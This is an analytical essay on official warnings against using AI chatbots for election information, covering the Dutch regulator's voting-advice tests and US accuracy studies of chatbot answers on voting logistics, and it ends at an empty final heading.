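# When institutions advise people not to use AI chatbots

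## What it means to advise people not to use a chatbot

A week before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised voters not to ask AI chatbots which party to choose (*AP warns*, 2025). It had compared four well-known chatbots with two established online voting guides and found that the chatbots kept putting the same two parties first, whatever the user asked.

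Election officials, health authorities, courts and bar associations have issued similar warnings, to the public or to their own members, against using general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which reply in ordinary prose to whatever a person types. Each warning raises three questions that people often confuse: how accurate the chatbot is, how accurate the alternative is, and whether anyone follows the advice. Even if a chatbot is quite inaccurate, the warning is useless if nobody follows it or if the people who do turn to a worse source.

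### How a chatbot can be fluent and wrong

A chatbot runs on a language model, which its developers have trained on an enormous body of text to produce likely continuations. In guidance for judges in England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) explained that public chatbots "do not provide answers from authoritative databases" but generate new text from the user's prompt and the training data. A chatbot therefore generates a filing deadline the same way it generates any other text, and a wrong deadline reads as smoothly as a correct one.

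The field calls these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traced them to both stages of training. In pretraining the model learns the patterns of its text. Spelling has patterns, but birthdays have none, so the model can reproduce a birthday only if the training text contained it often enough. The argument compares writing with judging. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and sort them by the probability that the model assigns to each. Then, leaving out small correction terms,

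rate of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × rate of errors in the sorting

If a model cannot tell true statements from false ones at all, it sorts about half of them wrongly, and the lower bound on its error rate approaches 100 percent. Birthdays are arbitrary facts, and if a fifth of those in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. A county's polling hours seem much closer to arbitrary facts like birthdays than to regular patterns like spelling rules.

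Developers then refine the model, partly to reduce such errors, but most of the tests they compete on give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

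Researchers disagree about how far these errors can be reduced. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the tests are scored, and they point out that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. But "all inputs" includes far more than questions about registration deadlines, and the proof doesn't estimate the error rate for those. There is also evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. So these errors can probably be greatly reduced but not eliminated.

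An answer can also be out of date. The Reuters Institute (2024), in *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o how many members the new European Parliament would have. In Italian and German, the model gave the old figure of 705 instead of 720, apparently without going online. An answer can also leave out something important. Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024), in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, had experts ask five models how to register to vote in Nevada, and four did not mention that the state allows registration on election day. The wrong answers in that exercise were on average longer than the right ones, which helped them look plausible.

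Those models are old. Current chatbots often search the web while answering: the software adds text from the results to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) describes web search with source links, along with voting information from a nonprofit partner, Democracy Works. Retrieval largely fixes the problem of outdated facts, but it also makes the answer depend on which page the search finds. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) tested six chatbots on addresses in every US county and found that many of the errors came from websites that were themselves wrong and appeared to be AI-generated.

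### Advice, rules, bans and refusals

The Dutch warning is abstention advice, meaning guidance from an institution telling people not to use AI chatbots for some purpose. Such advice needs to state the purpose. The regulator objected to chatbots as a source of voting advice, which is help in deciding which party or candidate to choose, but acknowledged that they can make election information more accessible. A warning about using chatbots for voting logistics, which covers when, where and how to vote, needs a different defence because those questions have official answers.

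Conditional advice accepts that people will use chatbots but asks them to take precautions. In *When It Comes to Secure And Fair Elections, Trust Matters* (2026), West Virginia's secretary of state, Warner, asked voters to treat AI answers as "a starting point, but never as the final authority" and to check them with his office or the county clerk. Officials do not always make clear whether they want people to avoid chatbots or to check the answers. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, told ABC News for *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) that voters should seek out trusted sources, above all the people who administer elections. A listener could take that either way.

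Professionals can be sanctioned for breaking a binding rule. The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales, as reproduced by Doughty Street Chambers, restates that legal representatives are responsible for what they put before a court and have a professional obligation to ensure that it is accurate. Under this duty, lawyers are free to choose their tools but must answer for the result. Self-represented litigants, who have no lawyer, have no such professional obligation, so a court that wants to influence them has to rely more on advice. An outright ban goes further than advice or a professional duty because it removes the choice. An employer would impose a ban if it blocked chatbots on its computers, as would a court if it rejected every filing drafted with AI.

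All of these act on the person, whereas in a model refusal the chatbot declines to answer a question. Refusal often comes with redirection, where the product sends the user to an official or vetted source, whether or not it also gives an answer. When the testers in the study by Angwin and colleagues asked where to vote in various zip codes, GPT-4 declined to list polling places and linked to official pages. The experts preferred this to the other models' long lists of addresses.

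Abstention by users and refusal by chatbots can substitute for each other. The Dutch regulator asked for both when it warned voters against using chatbots for voting advice and called on companies to prevent that use. A refusal affects everyone who asks, whereas a warning works only on people who have heard it and decide to comply. The two can also move in opposite directions. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were increasingly answering questions about the US midterm elections, while election officials continued to urge caution.

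### Which reasons a better model would remove

Institutions give many reasons for their warnings, usually several at once. A simple way to sort the reasons is to ask whether each would still hold if the chatbot never made a factual mistake.

Domain-specific alignment means the training, instructions, data connections and tests that make a model behave as one field requires. It would remove objections based on errors and outdated facts, which make up most of Warner's case: deadlines change, procedures vary from year to year, legislatures amend the law, and states differ. He gave ABC News another example. A voter in Harrison County, West Virginia, who leaves out the name of the state may get an answer for one of the seven other states that, by his count, also have a Harrison County. More general knowledge wouldn't fix that, but a chatbot could avoid the mistake by asking which state the voter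 meant before answering.

Confidentiality is a separate concern from the quality of a chatbot's answers. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the notice announcing the October 2025 guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary reminded judges not to enter private information into public AI tools. A judge who does so has disclosed that information even if the answer is flawless. A system under the court's own control might meet this objection, even with the same model, because it would change who holds the data.

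A more accurate model gives a lawyer less to correct, but the lawyer still signs the document, and the court still holds the lawyer accountable for anything false in it.

The independence of the voter's choice is the hardest reason to classify. Monique Verdier, vice-president of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, argued that chatbots may steer voters without their knowledge and that nobody can verify how the chatbots arrive at their advice. Both objections would apply even to a chatbot that described every party's programme accurately. Yet much of the regulator's evidence concerned inaccuracy. Some parties almost never came up as the first choice, even when the user's stated views matched theirs exactly, and a better model could fix that. The regulator also wrote that chatbots are "not currently suitable", which leaves room for it to change its position later. Someone who accepts the argument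 from independence should not expect greater accuracy to change their mind.

Sorting warnings by the reasons behind them helps show which ones need regular review. A warning based on error rates depends on the latest tests and should be dropped once the products improve enough, while one based on confidentiality or accountability can stand for years without new tests.

### The arithmetic of a warning

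Where the reason is error, it is possible to count what a warning achieves. Suppose that N people would have asked a chatbot. A share h of them hear the warning, and a share c of those comply. Let e_c be the chatbot's error rate, and let e_s be the average failure rate of the substitutes, a substitute being whatever a person does instead of asking a chatbot: visiting an official site, searching, consulting a professional, asking a friend, or doing nothing. Then

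failures avoided = N × h × c × (e_c − e_s)

In real cases N can be very large, since about half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The example uses N = 1,000 people with a question about how to vote. All its numbers are invented except the chatbot's error rate, which is rounded to 14 percent. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9 percent of answers were outdated or inaccurate in an October 2026 test of voting questions.

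Say that 40 percent of the 1,000 hear the warning and a quarter of those comply. That makes 100 people who switch. Had they asked the chatbot, it would have misinformed 14 of them. Instead they scatter:

| What the 100 do instead | People | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an official site | 60 | 1% | 0.6 |
| Use a search page | 30 | 10% | 3.0 |
| Give up | 10 | 100% | 10.0 |
| All substitutes | 100 | 13.6% | 13.6 |

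The warning has avoided 14 − 13.6 = 0.4 failures. If the ten who gave up had reached the official site instead, failures would fall to 0.7 + 3.0 = 3.7, and the warning would have avoided 10.3. The chatbot, the audience and the rate of compliance are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what people did instead of using the chatbot.

This is because reach and compliance only multiply the difference between e_c and e_s. If twice as many people hear the warning, the gain of 0.4 becomes 0.8, but if the difference is negative, reaching more people does more harm. Only a change in that difference can turn a gain into a loss, and in this example the margin is small. The warning breaks even when about 10.4 percent of switchers give up, if the rest are still split two to one between the official site and the search page. Above that percentage, the warning leaves people worse informed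 than no warning would.

"Failure" also has to mean the same thing on both sides of the comparison. In the October test, only 5.9 percent of the answers were bad enough to mislead a voter into, say, missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. By that stricter standard, the chatbot would have failed about six of the 100, and the ten who gave up would outnumber those six even if the official site and the search page never failed anyone. But chatbots may make people give up as well. Angwin and colleagues feared that half-right and contradictory answers would add up to have that effect, and a full count would include those people in e_c. The formula also assumes that the people who comply are typical. They may be the careful ones who would have checked the chatbot's answer anyway, in which case the warning helps less than the formula suggests.

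Even in the better version of the example, 900 people still ask the chatbot, and 126 of them get a bad answer. Conditional advice is meant for those 900 people. If they check the chatbot's answer against the official site, their failure rate is roughly the same as the site's.

There are fewer measurements of e_s than tests of chatbots, though some researchers have called for the comparison. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "it is important to think about what is the alternative", since few voters will spend hours in the county clerk's office. He added that a year earlier he would have sent voters to an internet search instead, but that the AI tools were becoming more accurate. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, said in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*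 (2026) that traditional search was never perfectly useful or neutral either. A search page may also now open with an AI summary, such as Google's AI Overview, so a voter who follows the warning and searches instead may still read an answer that a language model wrote.

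## American election officials and questions about how to vote

American officials advised voters not to use chatbots in 2024, when language models answered about half of all election questions incorrectly. The models have improved greatly since then, but the advice has changed little. How much of that advice do the newer tests still support?

### The tests and warnings of 2024

The one-half figure comes from the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study. In January 2024 it gathered more than 40 state and local election officials and AI experts, who put 26 questions to five models and voted on the 130 answers. Angwin and colleagues reported that 51 percent of the answers were inaccurate according to a majority of the raters, and that at least one rater objected to 63 percent. Majorities also judged 40 percent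 of the answers harmful, for example because they might discourage someone from voting. GPT-4 did best, with about one in five answers inaccurate, compared with nearly half for Claude and more than 60 percent for Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral.

Some of these errors could have kept someone from voting. When asked about a zip code in a mostly Black part of North Philadelphia, Gemini answered that no such voting precinct existed. Llama 2 wrote that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows. Most of the models left out Nevada's same-day registration. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state and one of the testers, said that anybody who relied on them close to election day "would have never voted".

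The sample was small, and the testers used an API, the interface programmers use to build a model into their own software. Voters use apps and websites. Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the analysis "meaningless" for that reason. He said Llama 2 was a model for developers, and that when Meta put the same questions to its consumer product, most of the answers pointed to state election authorities. Angwin and colleagues expected that voters would often use the developer versions unknowingly, through other companies' apps. In *AI doesn't have all the answers*, a newspaper article about the results, Nelson wrote that voters "should probably steer clear of AI models for voting information".

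Four days before the November 2024 presidential election, the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, issued a consumer alert about relying on AI chatbots for voting information. NBC Miami's *AI chatbots aren't reliable for voting information, government officials warn* (2024) quoted the alert at length. The office had asked several chatbots sample questions about voting and found that they "frequently provided inaccurate information". It warned that New Yorkers who relied on chatbots instead of official sources "could even lose their opportunity to vote". Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the same reporters that voters "categorically" should not use chatbots for voting information. Her organisation had tested chatbots from five companies on 77 election questions that July and found incorrect information in more than a third of the answers.

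Anthropic, the maker of Claude, agreed with James. Its spokesperson said that voters should consult official channels and that the company did not train Claude often enough for it to give real-time information about specific elections.

Based on the evidence from 2024, the warning was right. Chatbots failed a third to a half of the time, which is probably worse than official websites did.

### What state officials advised before the midterms

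In July 2026 three secretaries of state gave ABC News advice similar to James's, but their reasons were more varied. Simon of Minnesota appealed to trust in the people who run elections. Warner of West Virginia cited the Harrison County mix-up, which a voter can avoid by phoning the county clerk instead. Researchers will usually miss that kind of mistake in accuracy tests because they tend to name the state in the question.

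David Scanlan of New Hampshire was responding to a robocall that voters in his state received in early 2024, in which someone had used AI to imitate President Biden's voice. Officials then told voters that they could rely only on local election officials, the secretary of state or the attorney general, and Scanlan said they were "still driving that message home" for the midterms. The rule protects voters against impostors and covers chatbots only because it excludes every source except a few public offices, so more accurate chatbots would not remove the reason for it. Even so, Scanlan thinks that AI may eventually help election officials get information to voters quickly.

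### An error rate of zero

The most encouraging results come from States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), which tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. In September and October 2025, researchers asked how to register, when the primary is, and when the general election is in each of six states. They marked an answer inaccurate if any checkable claim in it conflicted with official state election websites. By that standard, 6.9 percent of Google's 216 answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's 281 were inaccurate, about 38 in total. In January and February 2026, the researchers collected another 402 answers and found no errors.

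By the usual rule of thumb, if n independent answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. At least 79 of the 402 answers were bare lists of links, which Google had started returning in place of prose and which contain little that could be wrong. That leaves at most 323 written answers, so the true rate could be about 1 percent, or somewhat higher because the researchers asked the same questions many times and the answers are not really independent. Even so, 1 percent is far below the figures from the autumn.

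It is harder to tell how much the chatbots improved, because the two rounds used different questions and covered different states. The second round repeated the original three questions and added others about voting by mail, polling places, candidates and vote counting, so it should have been the harder test. The change in states matters more. The second round covered only Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, while the autumn error rates combine those three with Nevada, North Carolina and Wisconsin. If most of the early errors concerned the three states left out of the second round, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

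The answers also left out candidates. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of declared candidates 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 35.7 percent for attorney general and 28.6 percent for secretary of state. Google's written summaries were incomplete in 43 to 44 percent of cases for all three offices. The samples must be small, since the governor figures would fit 16 incomplete lists out of 18 from ChatGPT and 4 out of 9 from Google. Much of the problem came from Arizona, where every list for governor was incomplete. At least nine candidates had declared there, and more were still filing.

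States United calls this a structural limitation, since candidates file and withdraw continuously while a chatbot looks things up only periodically. That seems too pessimistic, because a chatbot that searches the web when someone asks could use the state's current filing list. It usually used other sources instead. ChatGPT's answers about governor races cited Wikipedia between five and six times each on average, and answers about candidates almost never linked directly to a state election site. Omitting a candidate in February is also a different kind of failure from giving a wrong deadline. An incomplete list can affect whom a voter supports, but the voter can still register on time and find the polling place.

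States United considers it most important that an answer mention the state's official election website. ChatGPT did so in 39.4 percent of its answers and Google AI in 55.6 percent of its written answers. The rates were higher for the question about the nearest polling place, at 88.2 and 100 percent. States United says this is because the platforms cannot match a voter's address to a precinct map, so they have to send the voter to the state's lookup tool. In 2024, only GPT-4 handled the polling place question consistently well.

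The 39.4 percent is worse for some questions than for others. Someone who asks for the date of the general election and gets the right answer doesn't need a link, but someone who asks how to register does, because in many states people register on the official site.

### Why other tests found more errors

Four other tests from 2026 found factual errors or outdated information in 12 to 36 percent of answers. Two asked about voting rules. In June, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on 15 voter questions about each of ten states. In October, a consultancy tested seven products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using queries copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner announced the results.

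The other two studies covered different topics. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, including elections. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and pressed the chatbots to agree. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, described this approach in an interview for Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026).

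| Test (2026) | Questions | What counted as an error | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February | Registration, dates, places, candidates | Any false checkable claim | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June | State voting rules, in English | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good (Gardner), October | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate stated fact | 13.9% |
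| Brennan Center (Hendrix), published August | Conspiracy claims | Factual error | about 33% |
| Forum AI (Bloomberg Law), published May | Elections in the news | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |

The two highest figures are weak evidence about voting logistics. Norden said the Brennan Center was not studying practical questions about how or where to vote. Its finding that half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation counts broken links, many of them to federal pages the Trump administration had taken down. It would be misleading to cite that figure in a warning about polling hours. The study tested how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories, and they disputed every one, even under repeated pressure. De la Fuente and colleagues similarly found that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time.

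Forum AI's figure also depends on how long the answers are. *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, an article about the study, describes the first kind of failure as an answer that was wrong "in some detail", and longer answers contain more details. If each claim in an answer has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has about a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one error. A chatbot that gets nearly every fact right can therefore still fail a third of the time under this rule. The study's other headline figure, that 90 percent of election answers failed, combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources, so it is even less useful to someone who wants to know a deadline.

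The other three tests covered voting rules and had results of 0, 12 and 13.9 percent. The results differ partly because some questions were harder than others. States United asked questions such as when the general election is. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent legal changes, lawsuits or controversies, and more than half of their questions concerned rules particular to one state. They caution against treating their result as typical of the whole country.

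The choice of products matters at least as much. States United tested only ChatGPT and Google, and those two companies' models did best in the June test. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent, while the other four models ranged from 61 to 66 percent. In the October test, ChatGPT was wrong or outdated on one voting question in ten, Copilot on one in four and Claude on one in three. If all seven products supplied equal numbers of answers, the remaining four would have been wrong or outdated roughly 7 percent of the time on average. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, an error that could cause people to miss the chance to register.

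Graders also differ on which answers they count as misleading, and this changes the results a lot. De la Fuente and colleagues counted only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12 percent, as likely to mislead a voter seriously. They classed another 16 percent as incomplete or unclear, but their coding rules define these as answers whose core is correct but which could still lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. Including them brings the share of risky answers to near 29 percent. Innovating for the Public Good, by contrast, judged that fewer than half of the faulty answers it found could mislead anyone.

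Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the October test because part of it ran through the developer interface, and the nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version, McQue reported. OpenAI also disputed parts of the findings, and Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic's point is fair in general. De la Fuente and colleagues, who used developer interfaces for five of their six models, warn that these may lack the instructions and election safeguards of the consumer products. But Claude also did poorly in their test and was one of the two worst of six chatbots when Schaul and Duncan asked for voter guides, so the interface probably does not explain all of its poor results.

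ChatGPT made no errors in States United's test early in the year, fell short on 11 percent of answers in June, mostly under a stricter standard that included completeness, and was wrong on about 10 percent in October. Harder questions and stricter grading are more likely causes than newer versions becoming steadily worse at reading election websites. For the same reason, the fall from 51 percent in 2024 to 13.9 percent in 2026 is not a precise measure of progress, although the direction is clear.

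### What remains of the 2024 warning

James's claim that chatbots frequently give wrong answers about voting is out of date for ordinary questions put to the better products. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to register in Pennsylvania, for example, will very probably get correct instructions. But some chatbots still frequently give wrong answers, and all of them do on some questions.

One question about voting is what will be on a particular voter's ballot. Schaul and Duncan tested chatbots on this, using more than 3,000 voter guides that the chatbots produced. The guides left out the voter's congressional district 48 percent of the time, and 22 percent of the rest named the wrong one. About one guide in nine therefore listed a House race the voter could not vote in. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest such errors only because they usually named no district.

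Chatbots also answer voting questions less reliably in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues found that they answered 71 percent of the English questions accurately and completely, but only 55 percent of the Spanish ones. Gardner reported that in the October research, 32 percent of the Spanish voting answers were a refusal, an error message or nothing, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. An election office that publishes its warning only in English misses the Spanish speakers who most need it.

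The advice to use official sources has held up better, though these tests cannot measure how much better. Researchers checked answers about voting rules mainly against official websites, a method that makes those sites appear almost perfectly accurate. None of them measured how often ordinary voters find the right page on their state's website and understand it. States United concedes that the sites vary in quality and can contain errors. It argues for using them because the office that publishes a registration deadline is also responsible for administering it, so a change appears there first.

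The evidence no longer supports telling voters to avoid chatbots for all questions about voting logistics. It better supports telling them that they can use chatbots but should confirm deadlines, polling places and identification rules with an official source. Checking takes a few minutes, and a voter who misses a registration deadline may be unable to vote in that election. Officials could instead name the weaker chatbots, but the list would be out of date within months, and voters might take it as an endorsement of the chatbots left off.

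### How many voters asked anyway

Many Americans turned to AI for election information despite the warnings. Schaul and Duncan cite a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five had done so, though that figure is not limited to questions about how to vote. De la Fuente and colleagues, however, wrote that in recent surveys only a small proportion of voters knowingly used chatbots for information about politics and elections. They expected that share to grow. Chatbot use in general has risen from a third of adults in 2024 to half now, according to Pew figures cited by States United.

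On Claude.ai, questions about elections peak on Election Day, when voters have the least time to recover from a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51 percent of US conversations concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the share was above 5 percent on Election Day, and that most of the people asking wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood.

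None of the tests, warnings and news reports described here identifies a voter who lost the chance to vote because of a chatbot. The voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) had mostly used chatbots to research or choose candidates, and their complaints were mild. Chris Johnson, an Atlanta voter, said he felt a bit lazy and was not sure everything ChatGPT told him was correct.

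The harm James described is therefore a plausible inference from error rates, but the evidence here includes no confirmed case. The lack of confirmed cases after two national elections is only a weak reason to doubt the harm, because such cases would be hard to detect. A voter who believes a false deadline may stay at home, and an election office that turns away a late registrant has little reason to ask where the wrong date came from.

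## The Dutch regulator and questions about whom to vote for

Voters can look up a registration deadline on an official website, but not whom to vote for. Dutch voters also have many parties to choose from. *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (Parodi and Sterling, 2025) reported that 15 parties held seats in parliament when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens issued its warning on 21 October 2025, eight days before the election. The regulator had evidence that chatbots chose badly among those parties, but it also had objections that would remain even if they chose better.

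### How the regulator tested the chatbots

The regulator began by creating fictional voters, with 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament, according to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025). Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gave a total of 1,500, which would be 100 for each of the 15 parties, so the two reports may be counting different things.

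It gave the profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, and asked for the three parties that best fitted each profile. It then compared the answers with the results from StemWijzer and Kieskompas, the two established online voting guides. These guides ask about 30 questions and show which parties' positions are closest to the user's answers. They use an analysis of the parties' programmes that anyone can inspect, and they don't use a language model.

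The chatbots' first choice was either the Party for Freedom (PVV), the hard-right party of Geert Wilders, or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56 percent of cases. The share was above 80 percent for one chatbot. If all four received the same profiles, the other three averaged about 48 percent. The regulator's announcement did not name the chatbot with the highest share, so voters could not avoid it specifically.

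If the profiles were spread evenly over 15 parties and a chatbot matched every profile to its own party, those two parties would come first in 2/15, or 13 percent, of cases, rather than 56 percent. At least 43 percent of the answers (56 − 13) therefore put one of the two first for a profile that belonged to another party. Opinion polls at the time gave the two parties 20 and 16 percent of the vote, so a chatbot that ignored the profiles and picked parties in proportion to their popularity would have put one of them first only 36 percent of the time.

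Four parties almost never came first: the farmers' party BBB, the Christian democratic CDA, the Calvinist SGP and DENK. Joost van der Burgt, the regulator's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a single left-wing party had "sucked up all the votes in that corner", and that a single right-wing party had done the same. He suggested that a model picks whichever party seems a safe choice for the user's side of the spectrum and has trouble telling similar parties apart. That fits most of the results, but it doesn't explain why the chatbots surprisingly often recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with comparatively little media coverage. The centrist party D66, which the chatbots seldom put first, won the most votes, narrowly ahead of the PVV, according to International IDEA's *Parliamentary Elections, 29 October 2025*.

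### How far the test resembles real voters

A profile built to fit one party is useful for testing because it has a right answer. Real voters may agree with one party about housing and another about immigration, and many will type a sentence or two about themselves instead of a full list of positions. Some will ask follow-up questions. The test measured how well chatbots match a set of policy views to a party, which is only part of what happens when someone asks for advice.

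It also gave small parties as much weight as large ones. Few Dutch voters support the SGP, but its profiles apparently counted as much as the PVV's. More than a third of the electorate already favoured one of the two parties that the chatbots preferred, so a chatbot would probably send well under 43 percent of real users to the wrong party. The headline figure also covers only first choices, although the regulator asked for three. A chatbot that ranked the CDA second for a CDA voter would have made a smaller mistake than one that left it out.

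The voting guides are also an imperfect benchmark. Their makers decide which 30 statements to include, how to code each party's position and how to measure the distance between a party and a user. Suppose a voter agrees with one party on 18 of 30 statements and with another on 17. Replacing two of the statements could reverse the order, and neither result would be a mistake. A chatbot that disagrees with StemWijzer about two similar parties is therefore not necessarily wrong. But the choice of statements cannot explain why such different profiles kept producing the same two parties, or why some parties almost never came first even when the profile matched their views exactly. These patterns are the regulator's strongest evidence because they hardly depend on the guides.

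A Danish study found a similar pattern with more realistic profiles. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues, whose research is described in University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper-style candidate test. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

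Both studies found that chatbots concentrate their recommendations on a few parties, but the kinds of party differed. The Dutch regulator complained of a polarised picture in which the centre nearly disappeared, whereas one of the three Danish favourites, the Moderates, is a centrist party. Brandl's team found that every model's answers to political questions put it in the centre or left of centre. A general lean to the left would not explain why Dutch chatbots so often recommended Wilders's party.

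The Danish team collected its data in February and March 2026, so the problem was not limited to the models of the previous autumn. However, the researchers gave the models no background information, so the answers depended on what the models had learned in training. A chatbot that reads the parties' current programmes before answering might do much better.

### Influence that a voter cannot check

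The regulator also objected that voters cannot see how a chatbot reaches its advice, even when the advice is good. Van der Burgt said of chatbots that neither the regulator, the public nor journalists could work out "why exactly they will produce a certain answer", while the voting guides' method is open.

A voter can check only part of a single recommendation. If a chatbot says that a party wants to lower rents, the voter can look that up in the party's programme, but can't look up why rents counted for more than defence in the final ranking. Asking the chatbot doesn't settle it, because its explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. Outsiders can, however, check a chatbot's recommendations in bulk, as the regulator did by feeding in hundreds of profiles and counting the results. Regular tests of this kind could catch a chatbot that favours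 certain parties, although researchers would have to repeat them whenever a company changed its model.

If a model gives the correct voting deadline more often, everyone will agree that it has improved. Voting advice is harder to judge, because two well-informed and honest advisers can recommend different parties to the same person if they weigh the issues differently. A voting guide at least lets the user see which issues it includes. A chatbot's weighting may come from its training data without anyone having chosen it. International IDEA noted that the regulator did not consider the bias deliberate, and its argument applies even if chatbots steer voters by accident.

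The objection is weaker when a chatbot describes the parties and lets the voter weigh them. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that asking ChatGPT for the best party just before voting was "a hard no", but that AI could help people learn about politics. He also said that someone who doesn't understand 10 of the 38 statements in Germany's Wahl-O-Mat voting guide may end up clicking at random, whereas a chatbot can explain the terms. In his research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. They may not actually have been better informed, but voting guides do need to be understandable to work.

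Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has been helping to develop a chatbot for Dutch voters as a compromise. It explains the statements and difficult terms using answers that researchers wrote in advance, which keeps the content under control but sacrifices most of a language model's flexibility.

### A substitute close at hand

Voters could easily follow the Dutch warning. Anyone prepared to describe their views to a chatbot could instead answer 30 questions on StemWijzer, a free tool designed to help people decide whom to vote for, and get a result within minutes. Few people therefore had reason to give up on getting advice.

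Dutch voters also know these guides well. In an Ipsos I&O survey of 3,963 eligible voters after the municipal elections of March 2026, 44 percent of those who had consulted information to decide their vote had used a voting guide (Carmiggelt and van de Koppel, 2026, *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Gemeenteraadsverkiezingen 2026*). Most users found the guides easy to use. Voters would lose more by following the same warning in a country without such guides, where they would probably turn to campaign advertising, friends or a search page instead.

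The regulator was right to advise voters not to ask chatbots which party to vote for, because the chatbots it tested did this poorly and a better tool was available. The evidence doesn't support extending that advice to questions about what a particular party proposes, whose answers a voter can check.

### How many voters meant to ask

The regulator said a growing number of voters were using chatbots for voting advice but gave no figure. A week after the warning, AlgoSoc, a research consortium of Dutch universities, published one in *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI for election* (2025). Its researchers de León, Votta and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam had surveyed 1,220 citizens before the election, asking how likely they were to consult ChatGPT or another AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues.

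| Age | Likely | Might | Not likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

Younger adults were almost three times as likely as the oldest group to expect to ask AI. One in ten respondents called it likely, which the researchers extrapolated to about 1.8 million citizens. That number seems too high, because it is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the 13.6 million registered voters would be about 1.4 million. The question also covered more than the regulator's warning did, since someone who only wanted a chatbot to explain a pension proposal could truthfully answer "likely". But de León and colleagues suspected that some respondents were reluctant to admit they would ask AI, which would make the true share higher.

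Nearly seven in ten respondents worried about other people receiving incorrect political information from AI. The survey measured intentions and did not follow the same people after the warning, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

### What followed

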